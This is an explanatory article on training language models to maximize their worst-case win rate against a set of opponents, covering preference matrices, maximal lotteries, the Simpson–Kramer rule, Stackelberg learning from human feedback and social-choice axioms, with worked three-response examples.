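# Maximizing the Worst-Case Win Rate over a Set of Possible Opponents

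## What does it mean to maximize a worst-case win rate?

Maximizing a worst-case win rate is a way of training a system, usually a large language model, from comparisons between pairs of answers. Each comparison is between the system's answer and an opponent's, and the win rate is the proportion of comparisons the system wins. The usual methods raise the win rate against one opponent or the average over several. The worst-case method aims to make the system's lowest win rate against any opponent in a set as high as possible. These two goals can lead to different systems when preferences run in a circle, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because the best answer then depends on which answer it is compared with.

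### Policies, opponents and win rates

Preference training starts with a prompt, such as a text to summarize, and two candidate responses. A person or a second language model picks the better response. The model being trained is a *policy*, which means that it gives a probability distribution over responses for each prompt, so it may answer the same prompt differently the second time. The policy whose responses it has to beat is the *opponent*.

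For a single prompt, the raters' judgments fit into one table, the *preference matrix* P. Its entry for the responses y and y' is P(y beats y'), which Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, interpret as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y'. A tie counts as half a win, so P(y beats y') + P(y' beats y) = 1, and every response scores 0.5 against itself. The win rate of a policy π against an opponent ν is the average of the table's entries, weighted by how often each side produces each response:

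win rate of π against ν = Σ π(y) · P(y beats y') · ν(y') = πᵀPν

The sum runs over all pairs of responses, and with many prompts we also average over the prompts. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) also uses the matrix form on the right. This form is bilinear, meaning it is linear in π when ν is fixed and linear in ν when π is fixed. So against any known opponent, some single response does at least as well as any mixture of responses, and randomizing can help only when the opponent is not fixed in advance.

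*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives a reason to focus on the win rate. It proves that, up to a strictly increasing transformation of the preference probabilities, the win rate is the only evaluation of a model that respects both the preference between any two single responses and how often the model and its opponent produce them. However, neither the theorem nor the preference data determine the opponent, which the evaluator must supply.

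### One score per response

Most preference training avoids the question of the opponent by way of the *Bradley–Terry model*. It gives each response y a single score r(y) and sets

P(y beats y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard pipeline, developers fit the scores to a set of comparisons and then train the policy to maximize its expected score, minus a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy*, the model as it was before preference training. The penalty is a multiple of the KL divergence, Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts more probability on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. Munos and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a learned preference model may be more accurate on responses like those of the reference policy, and a developer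 may want to stay near a policy already known to be safe.

The Bradley–Terry model is a strong assumption. As Zhang and Ranganath point out, if A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7, then under the model A must beat C with probability of about 0.778, whatever the data show. But the assumption also makes the opponent irrelevant to the choice of response, because raising the score r(y) raises the chance of beating any y'. The response with the highest score is therefore the best reply to every opponent, and maximizing the score, the win rate against a fixed opponent and the worst-case win rate all lead to the same policy.

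This holds when the policy may be any distribution over responses, but it can fail when the policies are restricted. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three responses have scores 0, log 9 and log 2, and allowed policies must play the first response exactly twice as often as the second. The policy with the highest expected score, about 0.73, plays the first response with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3. Always playing the third response scores only about 0.69, yet it beats that policy 50 times in 99. The margin is tiny, but a KL penalty can impose a soft version of such a restriction, so score and win rate are not interchangeable in practice, even when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly.

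The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a cycle of preferences, since no three numbers satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that Bradley–Terry reward models did no better than random guessing on cyclic preferences. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) stresses that cycles can arise from pooling raters even when each rater is consistent.

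### The objective

Let Q be the *opponent set*, the collection of opponents against which the policy needs protection. The worst-case objective is

max over π of min over ν in Q of πᵀPν.

A policy's *guarantee* is its lowest win rate against any opponent in Q. Maximizing the worst-case win rate means choosing the policy with the highest guarantee, called the *maximin policy*. Adding opponents to Q can lower a policy's guarantee but never raise it.

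By contrast, the objective against one fixed opponent ν₀ is max over π of πᵀPν₀. A common choice for ν₀ is the reference policy itself. *Faster WIND* (2024) justifies maximizing that win rate by arguing that it is closer than a reward score to the metrics of common benchmarks. Because the win rate is bilinear, maximizing its average over several opponents is the same kind of problem. For example, the average win rate against ten opponents equals the win rate against one opponent that picks among the ten at random. Maximizing an average therefore still assumes a particular opponent, which is determined by the choice of weights.

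The designer chooses which opponents to include in Q. In Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which Munos and colleagues introduced, Q contains every policy. The worst opponent can therefore be strong in a different way on each prompt, so the guarantee applies to each prompt separately. If Q is instead a list of five released models, the guarantee applies only to the win rate averaged over prompts, and a policy can meet it while losing badly on a few prompts.

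### Three responses in a circle

Take one prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C, and three groups of annotators. The set-up comes from Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, who leave the sizes of the groups general. Here 40% of annotators rank A over B over C, 35% rank B over C over A, and 25% rank C over A over B. Each annotator is consistent. A beats B in the eyes of the 40% and the 25%, so with probability 0.65; B beats C for the 40% and the 35%, so with 0.75; and C beats A for the 35% and the 25%, so with 0.60. The preference matrix, with the row response against the column response, is:

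| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Bradley–Terry scores that matched the first two results would have A beating C about 85% of the time. The true figure is 40%.

The best reply to each opponent is the one with the highest win rate in that opponent's column. Against an opponent that always plays A, the best reply is C, with a win rate of 0.60. Against B it is A, with 0.65, and against C it is B, with 0.75. Training against a single fixed opponent produces one of these three replies, and each of them loses to something else in the table. Against an opponent that plays all three equally often, B is the best choice, with (0.35 + 0.50 + 0.75)/3 = 0.533, ahead of A with 0.517 and C with 0.450. But B wins only 35% of the time if the opponent always plays A.

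Now let Q contain A, B, C and every mixture of them. Because the win rate is linear in the opponent, a mixture can never be worse for the policy than the worst of its ingredients, so it is enough to check the three pure responses. Pásztor and colleagues give the solution in closed form for the case where no group reaches half the population. Each response gets a probability of one minus twice the share of the group that ranks it second. For A that is 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, for B it is 1 − 2 × 0.40 = 0.2, and for C it is 1 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.3. The win rates of this mixture are:

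- against A: 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.50
- against B: 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.50
- against C: 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.50

This mixture wins exactly half the time against every opponent in Q. No policy can guarantee more here, because every policy wins exactly half the time against an opponent that plays the same mixture. Voting theorists call this kind of randomized choice a maximal lottery. B, the best response to the average opponent, gets the smallest probability of the three.

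If the opponent does play A, B and C equally often, the maximin policy wins 50% of the time, while always playing B would win 53.3%. But the maximin policy's worst-case win rate is 50%, compared with 40%, 35% and 25% for always playing A, B and C respectively.

### Adding a copy of an opponent

Suppose we add an exact duplicate of B to the pool as a fourth opponent. The responses and people's opinions of them stay the same, but the average opponent now plays B half the time.

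| Policy | Average over A, B, C | Average over A, B, copy of B, C | Lowest win rate, with or without the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.517 | 0.550 | 0.40 |
| Always B | 0.533 | 0.525 | 0.35 |
| Always C | 0.450 | 0.400 | 0.25 |
| A 0.5, B 0.2, C 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.50 |

The best choice against the average changes from B to A, because A beats B and B now appears twice. The maximin policy does not change, because repeating an item in a list does not change the list's minimum. If the policy can also play the copy, it can split B's probability of 0.2 between the two versions in any way, which makes no difference to a rater.

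A KL penalty makes the flip smaller but doesn't remove it. For a fixed opponent, Zhang and Ranganath's solution gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference policy times exp(win rate/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. If the reference policy plays A, B and C equally often and β = 0.1, the trained policy plays them with probabilities 0.37, 0.44 and 0.19 before the copy is added, and 0.50, 0.39 and 0.11 afterwards.

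The argument goes back to *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018), which made it about ranking game-playing agents. In its example, three agents beat one another in a circle by equal margins, and uniform averaging correctly rates them equal. Adding a second copy of one agent moves the agent that beats it to the top of the averages. Elo ratings, the chess-style scores that many leaderboards use, have the same weakness, while ratings against the equilibrium mixture stay equal. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* also warns that a small change in the win rates changes the guarantee only a little but can change the equilibrium mixture abruptly. A near-copy of B therefore does little to the guarantee but may still change the policy noticeably.

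Later evidence also comes from ranking. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 language models on 500 prompts, then added redundant copies of prompts on which the top model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. Its Elo rank had dropped sharply by 250 added prompts, but its equilibrium rank was still first at 500. This test copied prompts and the example above copies an opponent, but the arithmetic of averages is the same. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026), adding eight near-copies of agents to a pool of eight generally raised the error in ranking the original eight, though some of that rise may come from having twice as many agents to evaluate.

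Liu and colleagues note that many methods select one equilibrium by starting from, or staying close to, a uniform distribution over the listed options. This distribution puts more weight on any option listed twice, so the result again depends on how many copies the list contains. The invariance in the table therefore holds for the plain minimum but not for objectives with this kind of penalty.

### Why the opponent may be unknown

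Developers often don't know at training time which opponent their model will face. If they did, they could train the best reply to it. In a public arena, where users submit prompts and choose between models' answers, a model faces whatever others have entered, and new competitors keep arriving. Automatic benchmarks tend to use a named baseline instead. AlpacaEval, for example, compares every model with GPT-4-Turbo. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) shows that when the judge's preferences are cyclic, the ranking is highly sensitive to the choice of baseline, so a new baseline can reorder the models. Developers also update their own models, and the previous release is a convenient but unrepresentative opponent. In the 17-model comparison by Liu and colleagues, the three top-ranked models gained most from comparisons with models in their own families and lost ground against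 the Mistral and Llama families. Liu and colleagues speculate that companies choose which models to release by testing them against their own earlier or smaller models. The judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was one of the three top-ranked models, so the exact ranking deserves little weight.

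## How is the objective related to the minimax winner of social choice theory?

Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into a single decision, and two of its rules are called "minimax". The Simpson–Kramer rule picks one alternative, while a maximal lottery picks at random, with probabilities calculated from the preference matrix. The worst-case objective can lead to either rule, depending on whether the opponent sees a response before answering it.

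### Two rules with one name

The Simpson–Kramer rule, which goes back to Simpson (1969) and Kramer (1977), compares alternatives by their worst head-to-head results. It picks the alternative y with the largest value of

min over y' of P(y beats y').

In the example with three groups of annotators, the lowest win rates of A, B and C are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, so the rule picks A. In *Split Cycle*, Holliday and Pacuit (2020) consider an election with the same kind of cycle and think the fairest choice is the candidate with the smallest defeat.

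A *maximal lottery* is a probability distribution p over the alternatives that wins at least half the time on average against each of them:

Σ p(y) · P(y beats y') ≥ 1/2 for every y'.

For a single prompt, a lottery over responses is the same thing as a policy. The mixture of 0.5 A, 0.2 B and 0.3 C from the example is a maximal lottery. Kreweras introduced the idea in 1965, and Fishburn studied it further in 1984. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015), economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists have since rediscovered it. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015), which studies learning from pairwise comparisons, named it the *von Neumann winner*. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) uses that name and cites both Kreweras and Dudík. Swamy and colleagues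 call it the "minimax winner" and cite Kreweras, Simpson, Kramer and Fishburn together for it. They define the randomized rule, but the Simpson and Kramer references describe a different one.

Unlike the version above, Kreweras's version used only the sign of each majority, as Brandl and colleagues note, so a win with 51% counts as much as a win with 75%. In the example, all three majorities then count the same, and the solution plays A, B and C a third of the time each. That mixture wins only 46.7% of comparisons against B. Developers can also end up using the sign version unintentionally. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), many reduce the judgments on each pair to the majority's verdict before training. This turns the 0.65 and the 0.75 in the preference matrix into a 1, so training on the result does not protect the policy's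 win rate among individual raters.

The Simpson–Kramer rule and maximal lotteries agree whenever there is a *Condorcet winner*, an alternative that beats every other head to head. Simpson–Kramer picks it because every other alternative loses at least one comparison, and the maximal lottery gives it probability 1. Choosing the alternative with the best average result can miss the Condorcet winner. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two of five people rank red first, green second and blue third, and the other three rank blue first, red second and green third. Blue wins both its comparisons by three to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. But red beats green unanimously and has the better average, and a Bradley–Terry reward model trained equally on all pairs would score red highest.

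### Why a maximal lottery always exists

A Condorcet winner may not exist, but a maximal lottery always does. The proof takes a few lines. Let the policy and its opponent both choose from all distributions over the same finite list of responses, and let v be the best guarantee:

v = max over π of min over ν of πᵀPν.

Because P(y beats y') + P(y' beats y) = 1, swapping the two sides gives πᵀPν = 1 − νᵀPπ. (The matrix with entries P − 1/2 is therefore antisymmetric: swapping the two responses flips the sign.) Then:

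1. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 says that the order of max and min makes no difference here, so v = min over ν of max over π of πᵀPν.
2. Substituting 1 − νᵀPπ gives v = 1 − max over ν of min over π of νᵀPπ.
3. The last expression is the definition of v with the letters exchanged. So v = 1 − v, and v = 1/2.

Some policy attains this maximum, because the win rate is continuous and the set of distributions is closed and bounded. That policy wins at least half the time against every opponent, including those that always give the same response, so it is a maximal lottery. Conversely, a maximal lottery wins at least half the time against each individual response, and therefore against every mixture of responses. The maximal lotteries are therefore exactly the maximin policies when every policy is a possible opponent. Dudík and colleagues prove the same result with the entries rescaled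 so that an even contest counts as 0.

Antisymmetry alone caps the guarantee at one half, as in the example. The minimax theorem shows that one half is attainable if mixtures are allowed. With single responses only, the best guarantee in the example is 0.40. For a restricted class of models, such as all decision trees of a certain kind, Dudík and colleagues form mixtures by drawing a whole model at random from the class. Swamy and colleagues point out that if the class is convex, a single policy in it behaves like the random draw.

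Without the KL penalty, the objective of Nash learning from human feedback also has maximal lotteries as its solutions. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove this and propose maximal lotteries as the target for alignment in general. Halpern and colleagues state the same equivalence for a single prompt with a finite list of responses. With the penalty, the equilibrium also has to stay near the reference policy and is usually no longer a maximal lottery.

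### What the adversary sees

In the definition of v, the opponent chooses ν knowing the policy π but not which response π will produce. By the minimax theorem, knowing π gains the opponent nothing, because the value would be the same if the opponent had to commit first. Seeing the response itself does help. An adversary who sees y can reply with whatever does best against y, so the policy's win rate becomes

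Σ π(y) · min over y' of P(y beats y').

Because the adversary moves after the response is drawn, this objective is an average of the responses' worst results, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. Randomizing therefore no longer helps, and the best policy puts all its probability on the response whose worst result is best, which is the Simpson–Kramer choice.

| Policy in the example | Win rate if the adversary sees only the policy | Win rate if the adversary sees each response |
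|---|---|---|
| Always A (Simpson–Kramer) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| A 0.5, B 0.2, C 0.3 (maximal lottery) | 0.50 | 0.345 |

The last entry is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.25. So the maximal lottery is better by 0.10 against one adversary and worse by 0.055 against the other.

The realistic adversary depends on the deployment. Two models in a public arena answer the same prompt without seeing each other's answers, so a competitor can at most study the policy in advance. An editing tool that rewrites a finished draft sees the response. Against such an adversary, the guaranteed win rate reaches one half only if there is a response that no alternative beats, and it can fall well below 0.40 when there are more alternatives.

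### The Leader and the Follower

Pásztor and colleagues built a training method around the adversary who sees the response. In Stackelberg learning from human feedback, a *Leader* policy π answers the prompt. A *Follower* policy ω then receives the prompt and the answer, with an instruction to improve on it, and writes an alternative. The objective is

max over π of min over ω of E[P(y beats y') + τ_F · KL(ω ‖ ω_ref)] − τ_L · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

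where y comes from the Leader, y' comes from the Follower, and the weights τ_L and τ_F keep each of them near its own reference policy. The name comes from a class of games in which one player commits first. In the standard version the second player sees only the first player's mixed strategy, and for the win rate that would lead back to the maximal lottery. Showing the Follower the actual response is what changes the solution.

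When both weights are zero, the Leader's problem is the one in the last column of the table. Pásztor and colleagues prove that a solution without randomization always exists in this case. In their three-group example, the Leader plays the favourite of the largest group, because each response's worst-case win rate equals the share of annotators who rank it first. With shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, the Leader plays A and is guaranteed 0.40, which matches the Simpson–Kramer result. The Follower answers A with C, C with B and B with A. If the three groups are equally large, any mixture of the responses is optimal.

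With both weights above zero the solution is unique, and Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, give it in closed form. They use the game for another purpose, to search for comparisons on which several preference models disagree, but their theorem covers any payoff. For win rates it says that the Leader plays each response with probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(s(y)/τ_L), where

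s(y) = −τ_F · log Σ ω_ref(y' | y) · exp(−P(y beats y')/τ_F).

The score s(y) is a soft minimum. It is close to y's worst result when τ_F, the strength of the penalty on the Follower, is near zero, and it approaches y's average win rate against the Follower's reference policy when τ_F is large. In the example, with a reference policy that plays A, B and C equally often, A has the highest score as long as τ_F is below about 0.47. Above that, the highest score goes to B, the best response to the average opponent.

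The proof by Pásztor and colleagues gives a different formula for the Leader. It replaces s(y) with the plain win rate against the Follower, omitting the Follower's penalty, although their objective includes that penalty and its size varies with the Leader's response. The solution is still unique, but the formula can rank responses wrongly. In the example at τ_F = 0.7, B scores higher than A with the penalty (0.514 to 0.509) but lower without it (0.496 to 0.502).

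### Merging populations

Voting theorists judge rules by axioms, which specify how a rule should behave when the voters or the alternatives change. *Population consistency* requires that if two groups of voters separately choose the same lottery, their union chooses it too. For example, if the annotators in each of two countries lead to the mixture of 0.5 A, 0.2 B and 0.3 C, the pooled annotators should lead to the same mixture. Maximal lotteries satisfy this axiom because the pooled preference matrix is a weighted average of the two separate ones, and a lottery that wins at least half the time under both matrices also does so under their average. Swamy and colleagues consider this property especially important for developers who reuse preference datasets.

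Simpson–Kramer fails the test, as an example with two equally large groups and four responses shows. In both groups, B beats A with 55%, C beats B with 60%, A beats C with 60%, and A and D tie. The groups disagree only about how D compares with B and C. In group 1, B beats D and D beats C, each with 60%. In group 2, D beats B and C beats D, each with 60%.

| Worst head-to-head result | A | B | C | D |
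|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Group 2 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Both together | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Each group picks A, but together they pick D, because D's defeats cancel out. Young and Levenglick proved in 1978 that Simpson–Kramer shares this problem with every other non-random rule that always picks Condorcet winners: they all violate population consistency.

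### Splitting an alternative into variants

*Composition consistency* concerns the alternatives. Suppose B comes in two versions, B₁ and B₂, which every annotator ranks next to each other. The axiom requires that A and C keep their probabilities, and that B₁ and B₂ split B's probability of 0.2 in the same proportions as if they were the only two options. If two thirds of annotators prefer B₁ to B₂, B₁ gets all of the 0.2, so the maximal lottery is 0.5 A, 0.2 B₁ and 0.3 C. A weaker axiom, *cloning consistency*, requires only that A and C keep their probabilities.

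Brandl and colleagues proved that, under technical conditions such as continuity, maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both population and composition consistency. Picking a random annotator and returning their favourite is population-consistent and cloning-consistent, but it fails composition consistency because only the annotators who rank a version of B first decide how B₁ and B₂ split B's share. If these were the only two options, all annotators would decide. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, extended the theorem to electorates with a finite number of voters. They also proved that no non-random rule can satisfy both population consistency and cloning consistency. Their uniqueness theorem needs an infinite supply of possible alternatives. With a finite supply of five or more, they report other rules that pass both tests and occasionally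 return additional lotteries. A language model with a maximum response length has an enormous but finite supply, so the theorem is a strong argument for maximal lotteries in this setting but not a strict proof.

The protection covers only exact variants. Halpern and colleagues warn that adding a near-copy can change a maximal lottery, however close the copy is. Suppose A and B tie, so one maximal lottery plays each half the time. If we add B', which ties with B but beats A 50.1% of the time, every maximal lottery gives A a probability of zero. The guaranteed win rate stays at one half, but half of the policy's answers change because of a difference that no annotator would notice.

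Simpson–Kramer can go wrong even with exact variants. An identical copy does no harm, because it ties with the original. But in voting theory, *clones* are alternatives that every voter ranks next to each other, and voters may have strong preferences among them. Suppose A in the example is replaced with A₁, A₂ and A₃, and that within each group of annotators A₁ beats A₂, A₂ beats A₃ and A₃ beats A₁, each with two thirds of the votes. Every version of A now has a worst result of 0.333, which is below B's 0.35, so the rule switches from A to B even though nobody's preferences among A, B and C have changed. The maximal lottery gives each version of A a probability of one sixth and keeps the probabilities of B and C the same.

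*Minimax is the best electoral system after all* (2016) replies by examining the margins between the clones in Tideman's original 1987 example and arguing for a narrower definition of clones, under which neither Tideman's example nor the paper's own contains any. The narrower definition is reasonable for paraphrases, since raters should be nearly indifferent between them, but it is less convincing for three versions of an answer that differ in length or tone, since raters can have strong preferences among those. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) instead repairs the rule by looking for sets of alternatives whose strongest defeat from outside the set is as weak as possible. The repaired rule is immune to clones but less decisive, and in the example it returns both A and B.

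### Electing a Condorcet loser

Simpson–Kramer can also pick a *Condorcet loser*, an alternative that loses to every other one. Suppose 45% of annotators rank response D first and 55% rank it last, while A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes. D loses every comparison, but only by 45 to 55, whereas A, B and C each lose once by 33 to 67, so the rule picks D.

A maximal lottery never gives any probability to a Condorcet loser. It wins at least half the time against every response and exactly half the time against itself, so it must win exactly half the time against each response it includes. But it would win more than half the time against a Condorcet loser. Here the maximal lottery gives A, B and C a probability of one third each.

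*Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) reports that Felsenthal rejected Simpson–Kramer over failures of this kind, then defends the rule. *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement* (2026) proves that no non-random voting method can always pick Condorcet winners, never pick Condorcet losers, and also satisfy positive involvement and resolvability. Positive involvement says that extra voters who rank a candidate first must not make that candidate lose, and resolvability says, roughly, that ties are easy to break. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023) derives the Condorcet-loser failure, for elections with up to four candidates, from a list of axioms that includes positive involvement.

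The choice of D looks less strange given the order of moves. An adversary who moves after seeing the response beats A, B or C two times in three but beats D only 55% of the time. D is therefore the right choice for limiting losses to that adversary, but the worst head-to-head result is a poor measure of how broadly people support a response.

### Are random answers acceptable?

The maximal lottery does better on the axioms, but it can give different answers to the same question. Pásztor and colleagues object that this is undesirable when users need consistency, reliability or a clear decision. Brandl and colleagues concede part of this point for elections, since many people would see choosing a president by lottery as a failure of democracy.

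One reply is that maximal lotteries randomize only when there is no Condorcet winner, and political elections usually have one. Brandl and colleagues cite a review of 37 empirical studies that found little sign of widespread cycles. They also cite simulations by Brandt and Seedig in which maximal lotteries gave positive probability to fewer than four alternatives on average, out of as many as 30. This evidence is weaker support for language models, because a prompt has far more than 50 possible responses. In the same simulations, with 15 voters, the chance of a Condorcet winner fell from 98% with three alternatives to 59% with 50. When Pásztor and colleagues compared 20 responses per prompt with a preference model built from five quality ratings, they found cycles on 57% of prompts. Some of those prompts may still have had a Condorcet winner, since a cycle among weaker responses does not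 rule one out.

Another reply is that lotteries suit repeated decisions, because the results even out. Brandl and colleagues make this argument for decisions such as where coworkers have lunch or which song an internet radio station plays next. A model that answers similar prompts for millions of users is closer to the radio station than to a presidential election. A fixed answer also consistently leaves those who dislike it unsatisfied. Swamy and colleagues describe a population whose two halves have opposite preferences, where a small error in a learned reward is enough to make the trained policy choose one half's preference almost every time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues make the same point about symmetric cycles, where chance events in training would decide which response every user gets.

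Pásztor and colleagues answer that their method serves individual users better when they can ask for another attempt. With three equally large groups, a user who likes A best gets A within two attempts 56% of the time and within three attempts 70% of the time if each attempt is an independent draw from the uniform mixture. If the Follower supplies the second and third attempts, the figures are 67% and 100%. But the whole gain comes from the Follower never repeating an answer in this example, so a model that drew from the uniform mixture without repeats would reach the same figures.

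The case for randomizing is strongest when the choice between responses is a matter of taste, as with the style of a summary. If A, B and C are incompatible instructions for taking a medicine, a cycle suggests that some raters are wrong, and choosing randomly among the responses they prefer does not make the advice safer. For questions of taste, a developer can remove much of the inconsistency by making the random choice once per user and keeping it. Each user then gets a stable answer, and an opponent who cannot see the random choices still faces the same mixture across all users.

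## How conservative does the objective become as the set of opponents grows?

If a policy can give any response, there is little reason to fear that training it against thousands of opponents will make it too cautious to do well against any of them. Its guaranteed win rate falls as the list of opponents grows, but never below one half, and a few opponents can bring it there as easily as thousands. The guarantee can be lower if the policy cannot randomize, if it lacks responses that its opponents have, or if the opponent can change from one prompt to the next.

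### Adding opponents one at a time

The value v(Q) is the highest worst-case win rate that any policy can achieve against the opponent set Q. Adding opponents cannot raise any policy's worst-case win rate, so v(Q') ≤ v(Q) whenever Q' contains every opponent in Q.

In the example with three groups of annotators, suppose the only opponent always plays C. The best reply is B, which wins 75% of the time. Now add an opponent that always plays B. Always playing B wins only half the time against it, and the best policy becomes an equal mixture of A and B:

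- against B: 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.575
- against C: 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.575

No policy can guarantee a win rate above 0.575. Against an opponent that plays B 70% of the time and C 30% of the time, A and B each have a win rate of 0.575, and C has a win rate of 0.325. This 70/30 split is the *least favourable mixture*, the weighting of the opponents that makes the best achievable win rate as low as possible.

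Finally, if we add an opponent that always plays A, the equal mixture of A and B wins only 42.5% of the time against it. But the developer can retrain, and the new maximin policy is the maximal lottery (0.5 A, 0.2 B, 0.3 C), with a guarantee of 0.50. Testing an old policy against a new opponent therefore underestimates the guarantee achievable against the larger set.

Many additions, such as duplicates and mixtures of existing opponents, leave the guarantee unchanged. Adding a near-duplicate can lower it only slightly. If a new opponent's responses can be matched with those of an existing opponent so that they differ only 5% of the time, any policy's win rates against the two differ by at most 0.05, so the guarantee falls by at most 0.05.

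Adding a developer's own previous release as an opponent is different, because a policy wins exactly half the time against itself. Suppose the opponents are B and C, the best policy against them is an equal mixture of A and B, and the developer adds that mixture as a third opponent. The guarantee falls from 0.575 to 0.5225, and the best policy shifts to 65% A and 35% B. The guarantee can fall because the new opponent gives A half the time, which no mixture of B and C does.

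### Why the guarantee stops at one half

The lower limit follows from the minimax theorem and the fact that every policy ties with itself. Take a single prompt and a finite list of opponents, and let the policy be any distribution over responses.

1. By the minimax theorem, v(Q) equals the best achievable win rate against the least favourable mixture of the opponents. Call that mixture ν.
2. The policy can copy ν, and a policy that copies its opponent wins half the time. So v(Q) ≥ 1/2.
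3. If v(Q) = 1/2, no policy wins more than half the time against ν. Then ν wins at least half the time against every response, which makes it a maximal lottery.
4. Conversely, if some mixture of the opponents is a maximal lottery, no policy wins more than half the time against it, so v(Q) ≤ 1/2. Together with step 2, this gives v(Q) = 1/2.

The guarantee is therefore one half exactly when some mixture of the opponents is a maximal lottery. For the three-group example, the guarantees against every combination of the pure opponents are:

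| Opponents | Maximin policy | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| A | always C | 0.60 |
| B | always A | 0.65 |
| C | always B | 0.75 |
| A and B | 0.7 A, 0.3 C | 0.53 |
| A and C | 0.2 B, 0.8 C | 0.55 |
| B and C | 0.5 A, 0.5 B | 0.575 |
| A, B and C | 0.5 A, 0.2 B, 0.3 C | 0.50 |

The maximal lottery in this example mixes all three responses, so no two of the pure opponents bring the guarantee down to 0.50. A million opponents that all mix B and C in different proportions leave it at 0.575 or higher, while a single opponent that plays the maximal lottery lowers it to 0.50. The number of opponents is a poor measure of how demanding the set is, because the guarantee depends on how close some mixture of them comes to being unbeatable. If there is a mixture that no response beats more than 52% of the time, the guarantee is at most 0.52.

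With many prompts, the mixture is over whole models, so each model has the same weight on every prompt. The guarantee is then exactly one half only if a single set of weights gives a maximal lottery on every prompt. That is unlikely for a short list of released models, so a policy that could give any response would usually have a guarantee somewhat above one half.

Step 2 requires only that the policy can copy any mixture of its opponents, not that it has access to every possible response. Swamy and colleagues meet this condition by letting both sides choose from the same convex class of policies.

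### A low guarantee is not the same as a costly policy

A policy with a worst-case win rate of only one half may already be doing as well as possible against every opponent. Suppose preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and three responses have strengths (exponentials of their scores) of 1, 2 and 4. The strongest response beats the weakest with probability 4/5 and the middle one with probability 4/6. The table shows this example and the cyclic one side by side as opponents are added.

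| Number of opponents | Bradley–Terry: guarantee and policy | Cycle: guarantee and policy |
|---|---|---|
| One (the weakest; C) | 0.80, always the strongest | 0.75, always B |
| Two (add the middle one; add B) | 0.667, always the strongest | 0.575, A and B equally |
| Three (add the strongest; add A) | 0.50, always the strongest | 0.50, the maximal lottery |

The guarantees fall at a similar rate, but under Bradley–Terry the policy never changes. Its guarantee falls only because the competition has become stronger, and optimizing against the strongest opponent does not lower the policy's win rate against the weakest.

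In the cycle, each new opponent changes the policy. The win rate lost to caution against a given opponent, called *regret*, is the best achievable win rate against that opponent minus the maximin policy's win rate. The maximal lottery wins 50% of the time against C, while B would win 75% of the time, so the regret against C is 0.25. The regret is 0.15 against B and 0.10 against A.

The developer takes one of these losses in win rate only if the opponent is predictable. Against an opponent that plays the three responses equally often, the loss is just 0.033. Standard training can also lead to B, the best reply to that opponent. Halpern and colleagues show that a Bradley–Terry reward model with unlimited comparisons, which can give each response any score, ranks responses by their average win rate against the responses in the training comparisons. Voting theorists call this average the *Borda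 score*. If the training pairs cover A, B and C equally, B has the highest score, even though it is weak against A.

If every response loses to some other response, every policy must do worse than the best reply against at least one opponent. Otherwise, some policy would be a best reply to every opponent, and so would each response it uses. Such a response would win against any alternative at least as often as that alternative wins against itself, which is half the time. It would therefore lose to nothing, which contradicts the assumption.

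Caution can lower the win rate against some opponents even when there is no cycle. In the election with red, green and blue from the previous section, the maximal lottery always picks blue, the Condorcet winner. Against green, red wins unanimously while blue wins only 60% of the time, so caution lowers the win rate by 0.40, more than anywhere in the cyclic example. Caution avoids any such loss only when one response has the highest win rate in every column of the preference matrix. The Bradley–Terry model ensures this, but a Condorcet winner alone does not.

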